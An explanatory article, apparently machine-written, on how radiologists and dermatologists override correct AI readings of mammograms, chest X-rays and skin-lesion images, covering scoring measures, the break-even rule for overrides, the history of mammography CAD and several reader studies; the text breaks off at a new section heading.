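# Radiologists and dermatologists overriding correct AI readings of medical images

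## How images are read with AI, and how the cost of an override is counted

Radiologists read X-rays and scans for signs of disease, and dermatologists examine the skin for cancers and other disorders. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of this work, and on some tasks they match or outperform specialists. Most are neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of labelled images. According to Knowable Magazine, radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026. With most of these tools, a clinician sees the AI's output and makes the final decision.

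When the clinician's final decision differs from the AI's reading, the clinician has overridden the AI. An override can correct an error, which is a large part of the case for keeping a clinician in charge, but it can also replace a correct reading with a wrong one. In several experiments, clinicians rejected more correct readings than they corrected wrong ones, and their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's readings. How much harm this does depends on the decision at stake and on how one counts the errors.

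### What the clinician decides

Screening mammography uses X-rays to examine the breasts of women who have no symptoms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied it in Germany, where women aged 50 to 69 have two images taken of each breast. The radiologist uses these images to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, not to diagnose cancer. Those tests can include ultrasound and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy (the removal of a tissue sample for the laboratory). Of every 1,000 women in the study, radiologists recalled about 42, about 10 had a biopsy, and 6 were found to have cancer.

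European breast screening programmes mostly use double reading, in which two radiologists each read every mammogram. In Germany, if either reader finds a mammogram suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* explains that British programmes bring in a third reader, the arbiter, when the first two disagree, whereas one reading is the norm in the United States. These second steps, here all called arbitration, serve mainly to limit the number of healthy women recalled. They also routinely overrule readers' suspicions, and the German consensus conferences dismissed nearly two-thirds of the cases that reached them. When an AI flags a mammogram in such a programme, the case enters a process that dismisses most suspicions.

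A chest X-ray usually begins with a question from a treating physician, and the answer can include several findings, such as fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. The radiologist judges how likely each finding is and whether it needs follow-up, partly from the patient's clinical history. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opaque patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but cancer becomes more probable if the patient has had no persistent cough. An AI that receives only the image cannot take this history into account.

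A dermatologist looks at a mole or other skin lesion, often through a dermatoscope (a hand-held magnifier with a built-in light), and decides whether to leave it, watch it for some months, or remove all or part of it for biopsy. The dermatologist often also chooses among several possible diagnoses, of which melanoma is the most feared.

### What the AI shows

Mammography systems usually produce a number. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, the commercial system in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, scores suspicious regions in each image from 0 to 100% and uses the highest score for the whole examination. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes a competitor, Transpara, which scores regions from 1 to 100 and the examination from 1 to 10. The German study used Vara MG, which instead tags the least suspicious examinations as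 "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it displays nothing unless the radiologist judges the examination unsuspicious. It then shows an alert with the region marked, which the radiologist must accept or reject. Overriding the AI in that design is a deliberate act, whereas a radiologist who sees a score beside the image from the start can depart from the AI almost without noticing.

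AI systems that read chest X-rays typically output a list of findings. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw a probability for each finding. Other products give a yes or no for each finding and draw a box around its location. Skin lesion systems analyze a photograph and return a probability of malignancy or a ranked list of diagnoses. Few of these systems give reasons that a clinician could check, so a clinician who disagrees with the output must rely mostly on the image and whatever else is known about the patient.

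### How researchers score a reading

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader calls negative. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) covers 940 patients, 91 of whom had a nodule or mass visible on the X-ray. The AI flagged 70 of these 91, a sensitivity of 77%. It correctly left 758 of the other 849 patients unflagged, a specificity of 89%.

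The remaining 91 patients got a false alarm, so only 70 of the 161 positive outputs were right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 43%. PPV, the share of positive outputs that are correct, falls as the disease gets rarer. Only 21 of the patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI's PPV for that finding was 48% despite a specificity of 98%. A radiologist who overrides half of those alarms may therefore be making no mistake.

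Comparing a score with a threshold turns it into a yes or no, and the chosen threshold is called the operating point. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. To describe a reader's performance across all possible thresholds, researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at each one. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that the reader ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 Dutch screening radiologists rated their suspicion of each mammogram on a sliding scale and reached an AUC of 0.91.

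All of these measures need a reference standard, the answer against which the reading is scored. A biopsy is the most reliable, but only women who are recalled get one. For the rest, researchers wait to see whether cancer appears. The Danish study of Lunit's system counted a woman as free of cancer if none appeared before her next screening or within 24 months. A cancer found through symptoms during that gap is called an interval cancer. When radiologists dismiss an AI flag on a mammogram, usually no biopsy follows, so it can take years to learn whether the AI was right.

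Chest X-rays pose a different difficulty, because most findings have no definitive test. Short of surgery or an autopsy, only imaging can establish that a heart is enlarged. Basar and colleagues used computed tomography (CT), a more detailed scan, and then counted only the abnormalities that their radiologists could also see on the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists for probabilities and called a finding present when the average exceeded one half. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists label 1,100 chest X-rays for *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, and found that majority votes agreed with each other better than individual readers did. In a study that uses a panel, a "correct" AI reading is one that agrees with the panel's opinion, so a radiologist who overrides it could occasionally be right about the patient.

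### Four outcomes, and the break-even rule

There are four possible outcomes, because the AI's reading can be correct or wrong and the clinician can accept or override it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) calls them correct adherence, detrimental override (rejecting a correct reading), detrimental adherence (accepting a wrong one) and corrective override. Other researchers call detrimental override under-reliance and detrimental adherence over-reliance.

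Suppose an AI reads 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and gets 900 right. The clinician overrides 10% of its correct readings and 50% of its wrong ones.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct (900 cases) | 810 right | 90 wrong |
| AI wrong (100 cases) | 50 wrong | 50 right |

The clinician and the AI together get 810 + 50 = 860 cases right, 40 fewer than the AI alone. The clinician plainly has some ability to spot the AI's errors, since they override wrong readings at five times the rate of correct ones. But correct readings are nine times as numerous, so overrides turn 90 correct readings into errors and fix only 50 wrong ones.

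The general rule follows in two steps. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its correct readings that the clinician overrides, and *w* the share of its wrong readings that the clinician overrides. The accuracy of the pair is *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. This exceeds *a* only if (1 − *a*)*w* is greater than *ac*, or in other words if

*w* / *c* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

When the AI is 90% accurate, a clinician must override its wrong readings at nine times the rate of its correct ones to break even. The ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. With the AI at 90%, a clinician who overrides more than about 11% of its correct readings will do worse than the AI alone, even if they catch every one of its errors.

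In other words, overriding reduces errors overall only if the clinician is right in more than half of the disagreements. In the example, the clinician is right in 50 of 140. Being right is harder when there are more than two possible answers, as with a list of skin diagnoses, because a clinician can correctly reject the AI's diagnosis and then pick another wrong one.

People can fall well short of the rule in practice. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. To match the AI's accuracy, participants needed to override its wrong advice at 3 times the rate they overrode its correct advice. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, a ratio of 1.4, and were right about 64% of the time. These were laypeople pricing cars, so the figures are not evidence about radiology, but the same arithmetic applies.

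A count of overrides does not measure how much the AI influenced anyone. A clinician who accepts a reading may have reached the same answer before seeing it, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance in that case. To measure influence, researchers record a first answer before showing the AI's, or compare the aided group with a control group that never sees the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods.

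### Unequal costs and moving thresholds

So far every error has counted the same. That is seldom reasonable in medicine, least of all in screening. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist who recalled nobody would be right 99.4% of the time while missing every cancer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns against plain accuracy for similar reasons and recommends measures that weight each kind of error separately.

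The clinician who scored 860 would get the same score whether the overrides all turned AI negatives into recalls or all dismissed the AI's alarms, but the harm would differ. Suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as ten. If every override is a recall, the 90 wrong overrides are false alarms and the 50 right ones catch cancers that the AI would have missed, so the overrides add 90 units of harm and prevent 500. If every override dismisses an alarm, the clinician misses 90 cancers and spares 50 healthy women a recall, which adds 900 units and prevents 50. Multiplying the break-even ratio by the harm of the error that an override introduces, divided by the harm of the error that it removes, accounts for this difference. For an AI with 90% accuracy, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.9 in the first case and rises to 90 in the second.

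*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) estimates that radiologists treat missing a pneumonia as worse than falsely diagnosing one, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly set lower thresholds for that reason. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist should call a case positive once the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the radiologist should call any case with more than about a 9% chance of disease positive. A radiologist who puts the chance at 15% would then be right to override a negative AI reading, even though 85 of 100 such patients would not have the disease.

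A change in threshold can also be mistaken for a loss of skill. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* distinguishes a move to a higher ROC curve, which is a real gain in telling cancers from healthy breasts, from a move along the same curve, which is only a change in readiness to recall. For Dutch radiologists, van der Waal and colleagues estimated that flagging one more mammogram in every hundred would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, or one extra cancer for roughly every 34 extra flags. The percentage of correct decisions would fall by almost one point, although the radiologists could tell cancers from healthy breasts just as well as before. If an AI merely makes its users more cautious, a simple count of correct decisions will make them look worse.

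The same problem arises when the AI decides alone, because its measured performance depends on the cut-off. One remedy is to choose a cut-off at which the AI matches human readers on either sensitivity or specificity, then compare them on the other. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a cut-off of 40 out of 100, which earlier work had chosen to match the specificity of the average screening radiologist.

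### Three comparisons

The worked example doesn't give the clinician's score without the AI. If that score were 820 out of 1,000, the aided clinician's 860 would be 40 higher than the unaided score and 40 lower than the AI's score alone, and either comparison would be accurate in a headline.

For a hospital that will keep its radiologists in charge and is deciding whether to buy an AI tool, the relevant comparison is between clinicians with and without AI help. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on average, AI predictions did not help. Comparing aided clinicians with the AI alone tests whether the clinician's power to override raises or lowers accuracy. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, in many fields, in which pairs of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two partners. The humans may still have gained a good deal from the help. The result also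 doesn't show that a hospital could do without the clinician, since an AI that handles seven chest findings can't assess an eighth.

Mammography adds a third comparison, between AI and a whole screening programme. Two readers and an arbiter together perform differently from any one of them, so an AI that beats the average radiologist does not necessarily beat double reading. Researchers also test AI as part of the programme, most often as the second reader, and how they handle disagreements can decide the result. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated such a programme from old records. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, the simulation used the historical arbitration decision, or the second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration. If both original readers had passed a mammogram as normal, there had been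 no arbitration, so the simulation automatically overrode the AI's flag and could never count a cancer that only the AI had flagged as detected.

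## From ignored computer prompts to algorithms that beat aided readers, 1998 to 2020

Radiologists were overriding computers long before neural networks could read images as well as a radiologist. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) programs, which mark suspicious spots on mammograms for the radiologist to check. Medicare, the public insurer of older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022, *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*).

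### A few true marks among thousands

CAD programs looked for masses and for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA's rules required radiologists to read the mammogram before looking at the program's marks. Radiologists could not drop a finding just because the program had not marked it. CAD could therefore only add suspicious findings, and most of the work it created was dismissing them.

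Nearly all of the marks were false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a program placed 340 marks on 120 sets of mammograms, an average of 2.8 per woman. It marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer. The other 31 women had interval cancers that earlier readers had not reported, and the program marked the right place in 16 of these women.

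In ordinary screening the proportion of useful marks is far lower, because few women have cancer. Suppose CAD lets a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, roughly what its supporters hoped for. At two to four marks per woman, the radiologist has to look at and reject 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Someone who rejected every mark without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. In an early study by Freer and Ulissey, which *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarises, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. With CAD, they still recalled 7.7% of women instead of 6.5%, and found about a fifth more cancers.

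In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) had eight radiologists read 300 examinations with and without CAD. The original radiologist had missed a cancer in 66 of the examinations, and the other 234 were from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and the number of women they called back by about 12%. An overall score that also accounted for where they located each lesion rose from 0.641 to 0.659, a change that could be due to chance. When the program had correctly marked a missed cancer, the radiologists ignored the prompt 71% of the time on average.

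These were difficult cancers, selected because someone had already missed them, so 71% is not an estimate for mammograms in general. But CAD was meant for cancers like these, since a prompt on an obvious tumour adds nothing.

The marks had some influence. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which covers 315 women with cancer and 861 without, readers were more likely to recall a woman if the program had marked her films. They were also more likely to recall a healthy woman if the mark was large. Part of the link between marks and recalls must come from the program and the reader responding to the same features in the image, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much the marks persuaded readers.

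Branch and colleagues told 28 radiologists how common cancer was in a group of women, how often an imaginary CAD system detected it, how often the system raised a false alarm, and whether it had flagged one woman's mammogram. The radiologists had to estimate the chance that she had cancer without seeing the mammogram. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the system flags 95% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women, a flagged woman has only about a 9% chance of cancer. Across all the combinations of numbers, the radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high, and they gave hardly any weight to the rarity of cancer. Yet in practice radiologists dismissed nearly every CAD mark, probably because they had repeatedly looked at marked spots and found nothing there, not because they had worked out how rarely a mark meant cancer.

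### CAD in American practice

Seven of 43 mammography facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women at these facilities had cancer during the CAD period, and chance could explain the difference. Across all 43 facilities, after adjustment for differences between patients and radiologists, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. Being more willing to recall patients would not by itself lower the AUC, so radiologists who used CAD also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts.

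In a larger follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006, which NEJM Clinician summarised, the harm looked smaller. Specificity fell by half a percentage point at the centres that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

The next set of data, from five regional registries between 2003 and 2009, removed two possible objections to these findings, that the radiologists were new to the software and that many of them worked from film. In the new data, 271 radiologists read 625,625 digital mammograms, about four-fifths of them with CAD. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

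Of these radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without, and their sensitivity was lower with it (83% against 90%). This is a subgroup result from an observational study, and facilities may have used CAD on harder mammograms. But CAD could plausibly have lowered sensitivity, because an earlier experiment had shown that radiologists were more likely to pass a visible lesion as normal if CAD had not marked it, which went against the FDA's rule. At the time, CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

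The early experiments had looked so much better partly because of their mix of cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the 120 cases with and without the marks. CAD raised the share of cancers they identified from 32% to 42%, and the share of healthy women they recalled from 17% to 24%. That came to 58 more cancers identified and 118 more false recalls, or two false recalls for each extra cancer, which most people would accept. But a quarter of the women in this set had cancer. In a screening population where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes would mean 0.6 more cancers identified and about 70 more false recalls per 1,000 women, or well over 100 false recalls for each extra cancer. The data from the 43 facilities led to a similar estimate of 157 recalls per additional cancer.

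Opinions differed on whether the software or its users were to blame. Radiology Today quoted Nishikawa, who thought CAD was hard to evaluate in clinics, partly because missed cancers are so rare. Both the software and its users deserve some blame, because a program that marks the images of four out of five healthy women is a poor guide, and radiologists who ignore 71% of its correct prompts lose most of the help it can give.

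### Scores in place of prompts

Nico Karssemeijer, who worked on CAD in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, thought CAD targeted the wrong kind of error. AuntMinnie's *CAD mass markers aid in reduction of mammographic interpretation errors* reports on his group's 2003 study, which distinguished search errors, where the radiologist does not report a visible lesion at all, from interpretation errors, where the radiologist reports the lesion but does not think it calls for action. Karssemeijer later said that misinterpretation was the much more common cause of missed cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection*. He also said that many radiologists had little confidence in CAD for masses because it raised so many false alarms.

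A mark on the image can correct a search error, but it does little for an interpretation error, because the radiologist has already looked at the spot and judged it harmless. A second opinion on how suspicious the spot is could help, and CAD programs could provide one, since they calculated a score for each region before determining whether to mark it.

One way to use the score is to have a formula combine it with the radiologist's own, in the simplest case by averaging the two. The radiologist marks and rates each suspicious region, and the program rates the same regions separately. The woman is recalled if the combined rating exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100, and a radiologist rates a mass in one woman at 40 and a mass in another at 45. Alone, the radiologist would recall neither. If the program rates the two masses at 80 and 10, the averages are 60 and 27.5,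 and the first woman is recalled. The radiologist has no prompt to dismiss, and the program's false marks elsewhere in the breast don't affect the result because the formula doesn't include them. However, the program can't catch a lesion that the radiologist failed to report.

Treating CAD as a separate reader produced modest gains. In the Nijmegen comparison, CAD helped with masses, though less than a second radiologist did. The same group later tried the idea on chest X-rays, with 12 radiologists and 300 images. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports that one radiologist found 64% of the lung nodules on average, a radiologist combined with CAD found 67.8%, and two radiologists found 73.1%.

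The other way was to leave the final judgment with the radiologist but hide the marks until the reader asked about a spot. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues had four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 cases on a workstation built for this purpose. When a reader selected a spot, the workstation showed the program's finding there, if there was one, with a malignancy rating. The readers detected more with this help and took hardly any longer, about 86 seconds per case instead of 85.

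Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, then compared the two displays. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with scores on request. The set contained 63 examinations with a mass found at screening, 17 with a cancer that screening had missed, 20 false alarms and 100 normal examinations. The researchers measured performance only at the low false alarm rates that screening can tolerate, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Performance was 0.57 unaided, did not change with ordinary prompts, and rose to 0.62 with scores on request.

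The CAD system was the same in both conditions, so at least part of CAD's failure came from how it presented its findings. Readers who have to ask CAD about a spot they already find suspicious get a graded answer about that spot and see no marks on places that never looked suspicious to them. An experiment with 12 readers doesn't establish that this would have worked in everyday screening, and prompts remained the usual design.

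Karssemeijer's group also proposed a use for CAD that did not depend on persuading the first readers. In AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD could work as second reader, Dutch researchers say*, they suggested sending a third radiologist the few mammograms that two radiologists had passed as normal but CAD had scored very high. Screening programmes have since tried versions of this with modern AI, which places far fewer false marks than CAD did. The old figures on false marks are therefore out of date, but the question of how radiologists respond to correct marks is still relevant.

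### Chest X-rays: the algorithm overtakes its users

Older CAD had done no better on chest images than on breast images. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) reported in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm* that it detected 47 to 76% of lung nodules, with about two to three false alarms per image. They trained their own deep learning system (a neural network with many layers) on about 88,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in Seoul to recognise lung cancer, tuberculosis, pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Several of the researchers worked for Lunit, whose mammography system appeared in the previous section.

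Fifteen physicians read every X-ray unaided, then looked at each one again with the algorithm's output and changed their answers if they wished. The published percentages imply a set of 200 X-rays, 103 of them abnormal. The AUCs were as follows.

| Readers | Unaided | Aided | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 physicians who were not radiologists | 0.814 | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| 5 general radiologists | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.983 |
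| 5 chest radiologists | 0.932 | 0.958 | 0.983 |

All three groups improved, and the least expert improved most. But each group closed only about half the gap between its unaided score and the algorithm's.

Two of the X-rays that Hwang and colleagues reproduce suggest what happened to the other half. One showed a faint nodule that turned out to be cancer, which 2 of the 15 physicians spotted unaided. After the algorithm marked it correctly, four more physicians accepted the mark, but nine still did not report the nodule. The other X-ray showed a subtle pneumonia that all 15 had missed. After seeing the algorithm's correct mark, seven changed their minds and eight did not.

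It would be unfair to call the physicians stubborn for rejecting these correct readings, because the algorithm had given the nodule a score of only 0.29 and the pneumonia 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hwang and colleagues had set two thresholds, a sensitive one at 0.16 and a stricter one at 0.46. At the stricter threshold, the algorithm alone would have called both X-rays normal.

Whether the algorithm beat chest radiologists who had its help also depends on the operating point. It classified 95.5% of the 200 X-rays correctly at the sensitive setting and 92% at the strict one, slightly below the aided chest radiologists' 93.6%. The algorithm had a higher AUC, which covers all thresholds, but Hwang and colleagues tested that lead for statistical significance only against unaided physicians. Its lead over aided general radiologists and non-radiologists is large enough to take seriously, but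 the difference between it and the aided chest radiologists is small.

A set like this one is a sensible way to compare readers. If only 1% of X-rays showed one of the four diseases, the researchers would have needed about 10,000 images to get 100 that showed disease, which is too many for a physician to read twice. Since everyone reads the same images, a set of 200 can also reveal a fairly small difference in skill.

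The test can't show how often the algorithm's alarms would be correct in a clinic. On a similar set of X-rays from French hospitals, about half of them abnormal, 86% of its alarms at the strict setting were correct. If only 1 patient in 100 had disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 6% of alarms correct. Physicians who saw mostly false alarms every day might well learn to dismiss them, as mammographers had done with CAD. The test's X-rays also came from the hospital that had supplied the training data. At the sensitive setting, the algorithm raised no false alarms on them but flagged 43% of the normal French X-rays. Each abnormal X-ray in the test showed only one of the four target diseases, which made the physicians' task much narrower than their usual one.

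### Tuberculosis in patients with HIV

In the next experiment, the physicians closed less of the gap. In *CheXaid*, Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to diagnose tuberculosis in South African hospital patients with HIV. The disease is hard to recognise in these patients because their X-rays often look atypical or even normal. The algorithm received the X-ray and eight facts about the patient, including age, temperature, oxygen level and blood counts. The researchers had first trained it on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Radiologists later used CheXpert's own algorithm in a much larger experiment.

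Thirteen South African physicians, with six months to 25 years of experience with the disease, each diagnosed 114 patients, half with the algorithm's help and half without. They always saw the X-ray and clinical information. With help, they also saw the algorithm's rating, in one of five categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a map of the regions that had most influenced it. The reference standard was a laboratory test for the bacterium, which is better than a panel's opinion.

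The physicians were right 60% of the time unaided and 65% with the algorithm's help, while the algorithm alone got 79% of the same cases right. By the formula from the previous section, they must have overridden between 18% and 44% of its correct readings. The lower figure assumes they never corrected an error of the algorithm, and the higher one assumes they corrected every error.

Each physician began with up to 104 practice cases and learned the true diagnosis after each one, so inexperience with the tool is not a good explanation. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the physicians mistrusted the algorithm or were too confident in their own diagnoses. They also wonder whether the five categories were too vague, especially the middle one, "possible", which covered probabilities from 40 to 60%. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

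The algorithm's 14-point lead in accuracy came from its specificity, which was 87% against 61% for the aided physicians. The physicians found more of the tuberculosis, with a sensitivity of 73% against the algorithm's 67%. In a group of 100 patients like these, of whom 41 have tuberculosis, the algorithm would spare about 15 patients a false diagnosis and miss two or three more true cases. Anyone who thinks a missed case is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the aided physicians at these settings, and that is a reasonable view of a disease that often kills untreated patients with HIV. With an AUC of 0.83, the algorithm could probably match the physicians' sensitivity at a lower threshold and still raise fewer false alarms, but nobody tested the physicians against that version.

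The algorithm outperformed the physicians because it made better use of the clinical facts, which they also had, not because it detected more in the X-ray. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained it without those facts, its accuracy dropped to 61%, about the same as that of an unaided physician.

The algorithm might not keep its advantage at other hospitals. The patients came from two earlier studies at hospitals in Cape Town, and the algorithm that reached 79% accuracy had been trained on patients from both. When it was trained on patients from one study and tested on those from the other, its accuracy was 67% in one direction and 60% in the other, close to what the physicians achieved with help. Some of the drop occurred because it had fewer patients to learn from in those tests, but a physician at a new hospital would still have had good reason to hesitate before deferring to it.

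### When the radiologists and the algorithm fail differently

In both experiments, a physician saw the algorithm's answer and decided how much weight to give it. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, had radiologists and an algorithm read the images separately, then combined their answers by a rule. They used 50 chest X-rays from patients with symptoms of pneumonia, 20 of whom had it. Thirteen radiologists from Stanford and Duke universities, in groups of seven and six, read each X-ray individually. Without talking to one another, the members of each group then settled on a joint answer using software in which they all pulled a marker across the screen towards the probability they favoured.

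| Reader | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual radiologists, group of seven | 75% | 64% | 82% |
| Individual radiologists, group of six | 78% | 63% | 88% |
| Radiologists deciding as a group | 84% | 70% | 93% |
| CheXNet, an earlier algorithm | 70% | 45% | 87% |
| CheXMax, the same design with better training data | 82% | 90% | 77% |
| CheXMax, with doubtful cases decided by the groups | 91% | 88% | 93% |

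CheXNet was worse than the average radiologist, but retraining it on better-labelled X-rays put it ahead. CheXMax and the groups were about equally accurate. CheXMax missed very little pneumonia but raised too many false alarms, while the groups seldom raised false alarms but missed almost a third of the pneumonia.

CheXMax gave each X-ray a probability of pneumonia and counted anything above about 4% as positive. The combined method kept CheXMax's answer if the probability was below 2.5% or above 5.5%. Otherwise, as happened for 20 of the 50 X-rays, it used the radiologists' joint answer. Both groups of radiologists read all 50, so this produced 100 decisions, of which CheXMax alone would have got 82 right. The radiologists changed 11 of its answers, ten correctly and one wrongly, which brought the number of correct decisions to 91.

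The radiologists and CheXMax disagreed on 24 of the 100 decisions and were right about equally often, so using the radiologists' reading in every disagreement would have barely improved accuracy. The rule worked because it used their reading only in disagreements where CheXMax was unsure. In the other 13 disagreements, the radiologists were right at most three times.

With only 20 cases of pneumonia, a single X-ray moves the sensitivity by five percentage points, so the exact figures are unreliable. The set also favored radiologists, because Patel and colleagues included a patient only if the radiologist on duty at the time had read the X-ray correctly by their reference standard. This excluded the images that people were most likely to misread. The gain persisted when the researchers varied the share of cases they passed to the radiologists between 6 and 32%, so it probably did not depend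 on a lucky choice of cut-offs for a doubtful case. They did not test showing CheXMax's answers to the groups during their deliberations, so it is unknown whether the radiologists would have corrected it as well if they had seen those answers.

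## Dermatologists and AI diagnoses of skin lesions, 2019 to 2026

A dermatologist examining a pigmented lesion has more diagnoses to choose from than the two answers allowed in the pneumonia experiment. Much of the research uses the same seven: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common cancer that seldom spreads), actinic keratosis (a sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer) and four harmless types (moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions). The reader usually sees a single photograph, either ordinary or taken through a dermatoscope, and names the most likely diagnosis. In some experiments, the reader also decides whether to remove the lesion, treat it locally, monitor it or dismiss it.

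Biopsy gives a firmer reference standard than a panel's opinion of a chest X-ray, but dermatologists don't biopsy most lesions that look harmless, so it can confirm only some diagnoses. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) used a public test set of 1,511 images that later experiments have also used. Pathologists had examined 786 of the lesions. Another 458 were counted as benign because photographs showed no change over more than a year and a half, and nearly all the rest were diagnosed by expert consensus. The set leaves out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, so its cases are probably easier to diagnose than those seen in a clinic.

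### Which form of advice changes a diagnosis

Tschandl and colleagues recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The readers worked through batches of 28 images, four for each diagnosis. They diagnosed each image unaided and then again with one of four kinds of help:

- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
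- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant, as a single number
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had picked from a database
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

The seven probabilities raised the readers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The votes of earlier readers also helped, but the single probability of malignancy and the similar images did not. A reader can't tell from a high probability of malignancy whether the lesion is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma. The similar images required readers to work out the diagnosis themselves, which took 16.5 seconds on average instead of about 5, and readers opened fewer of them as the test went on. The same network produced the seven probabilities, the single probability and the similar images, so the difference between them came from the presentation and not the quality of the AI, as with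 the two CAD displays in Nijmegen.

The AI alone averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, which is the fair comparison because each batch contained equal numbers of each diagnosis. The aided readers therefore gained 13 points and ended up level with the AI. For individual readers, these figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that AI support improved accuracy over that of either AI or physicians alone. A later review, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, repeats the claim about clinicians with AI support. A calculation that averaged the AI's probabilities with the votes of three to five readers did beat the AI. It reached 81.0%, against 76.9% for the AI and 73.7% for the groups of readers without it.

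In 1,313 of the ratings with seven probabilities, the reader's first diagnosis differed from the AI's top choice. Readers switched to the AI's diagnosis in 685 of these and overrode it in 628. Their final accuracy was about the same as the AI's, so they must have rejected its correct diagnoses about as often as they avoided its errors. At most about half of the 628 overrides therefore rejected a correct diagnosis, and in some of the others both the reader and the AI were wrong.

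Readers generally kept their own diagnosis only when the AI ranked it second or third, and they were more likely to switch to the AI's top choice when the AI gave it a much higher probability than it gave theirs.

### Experience, confidence and faulty advice

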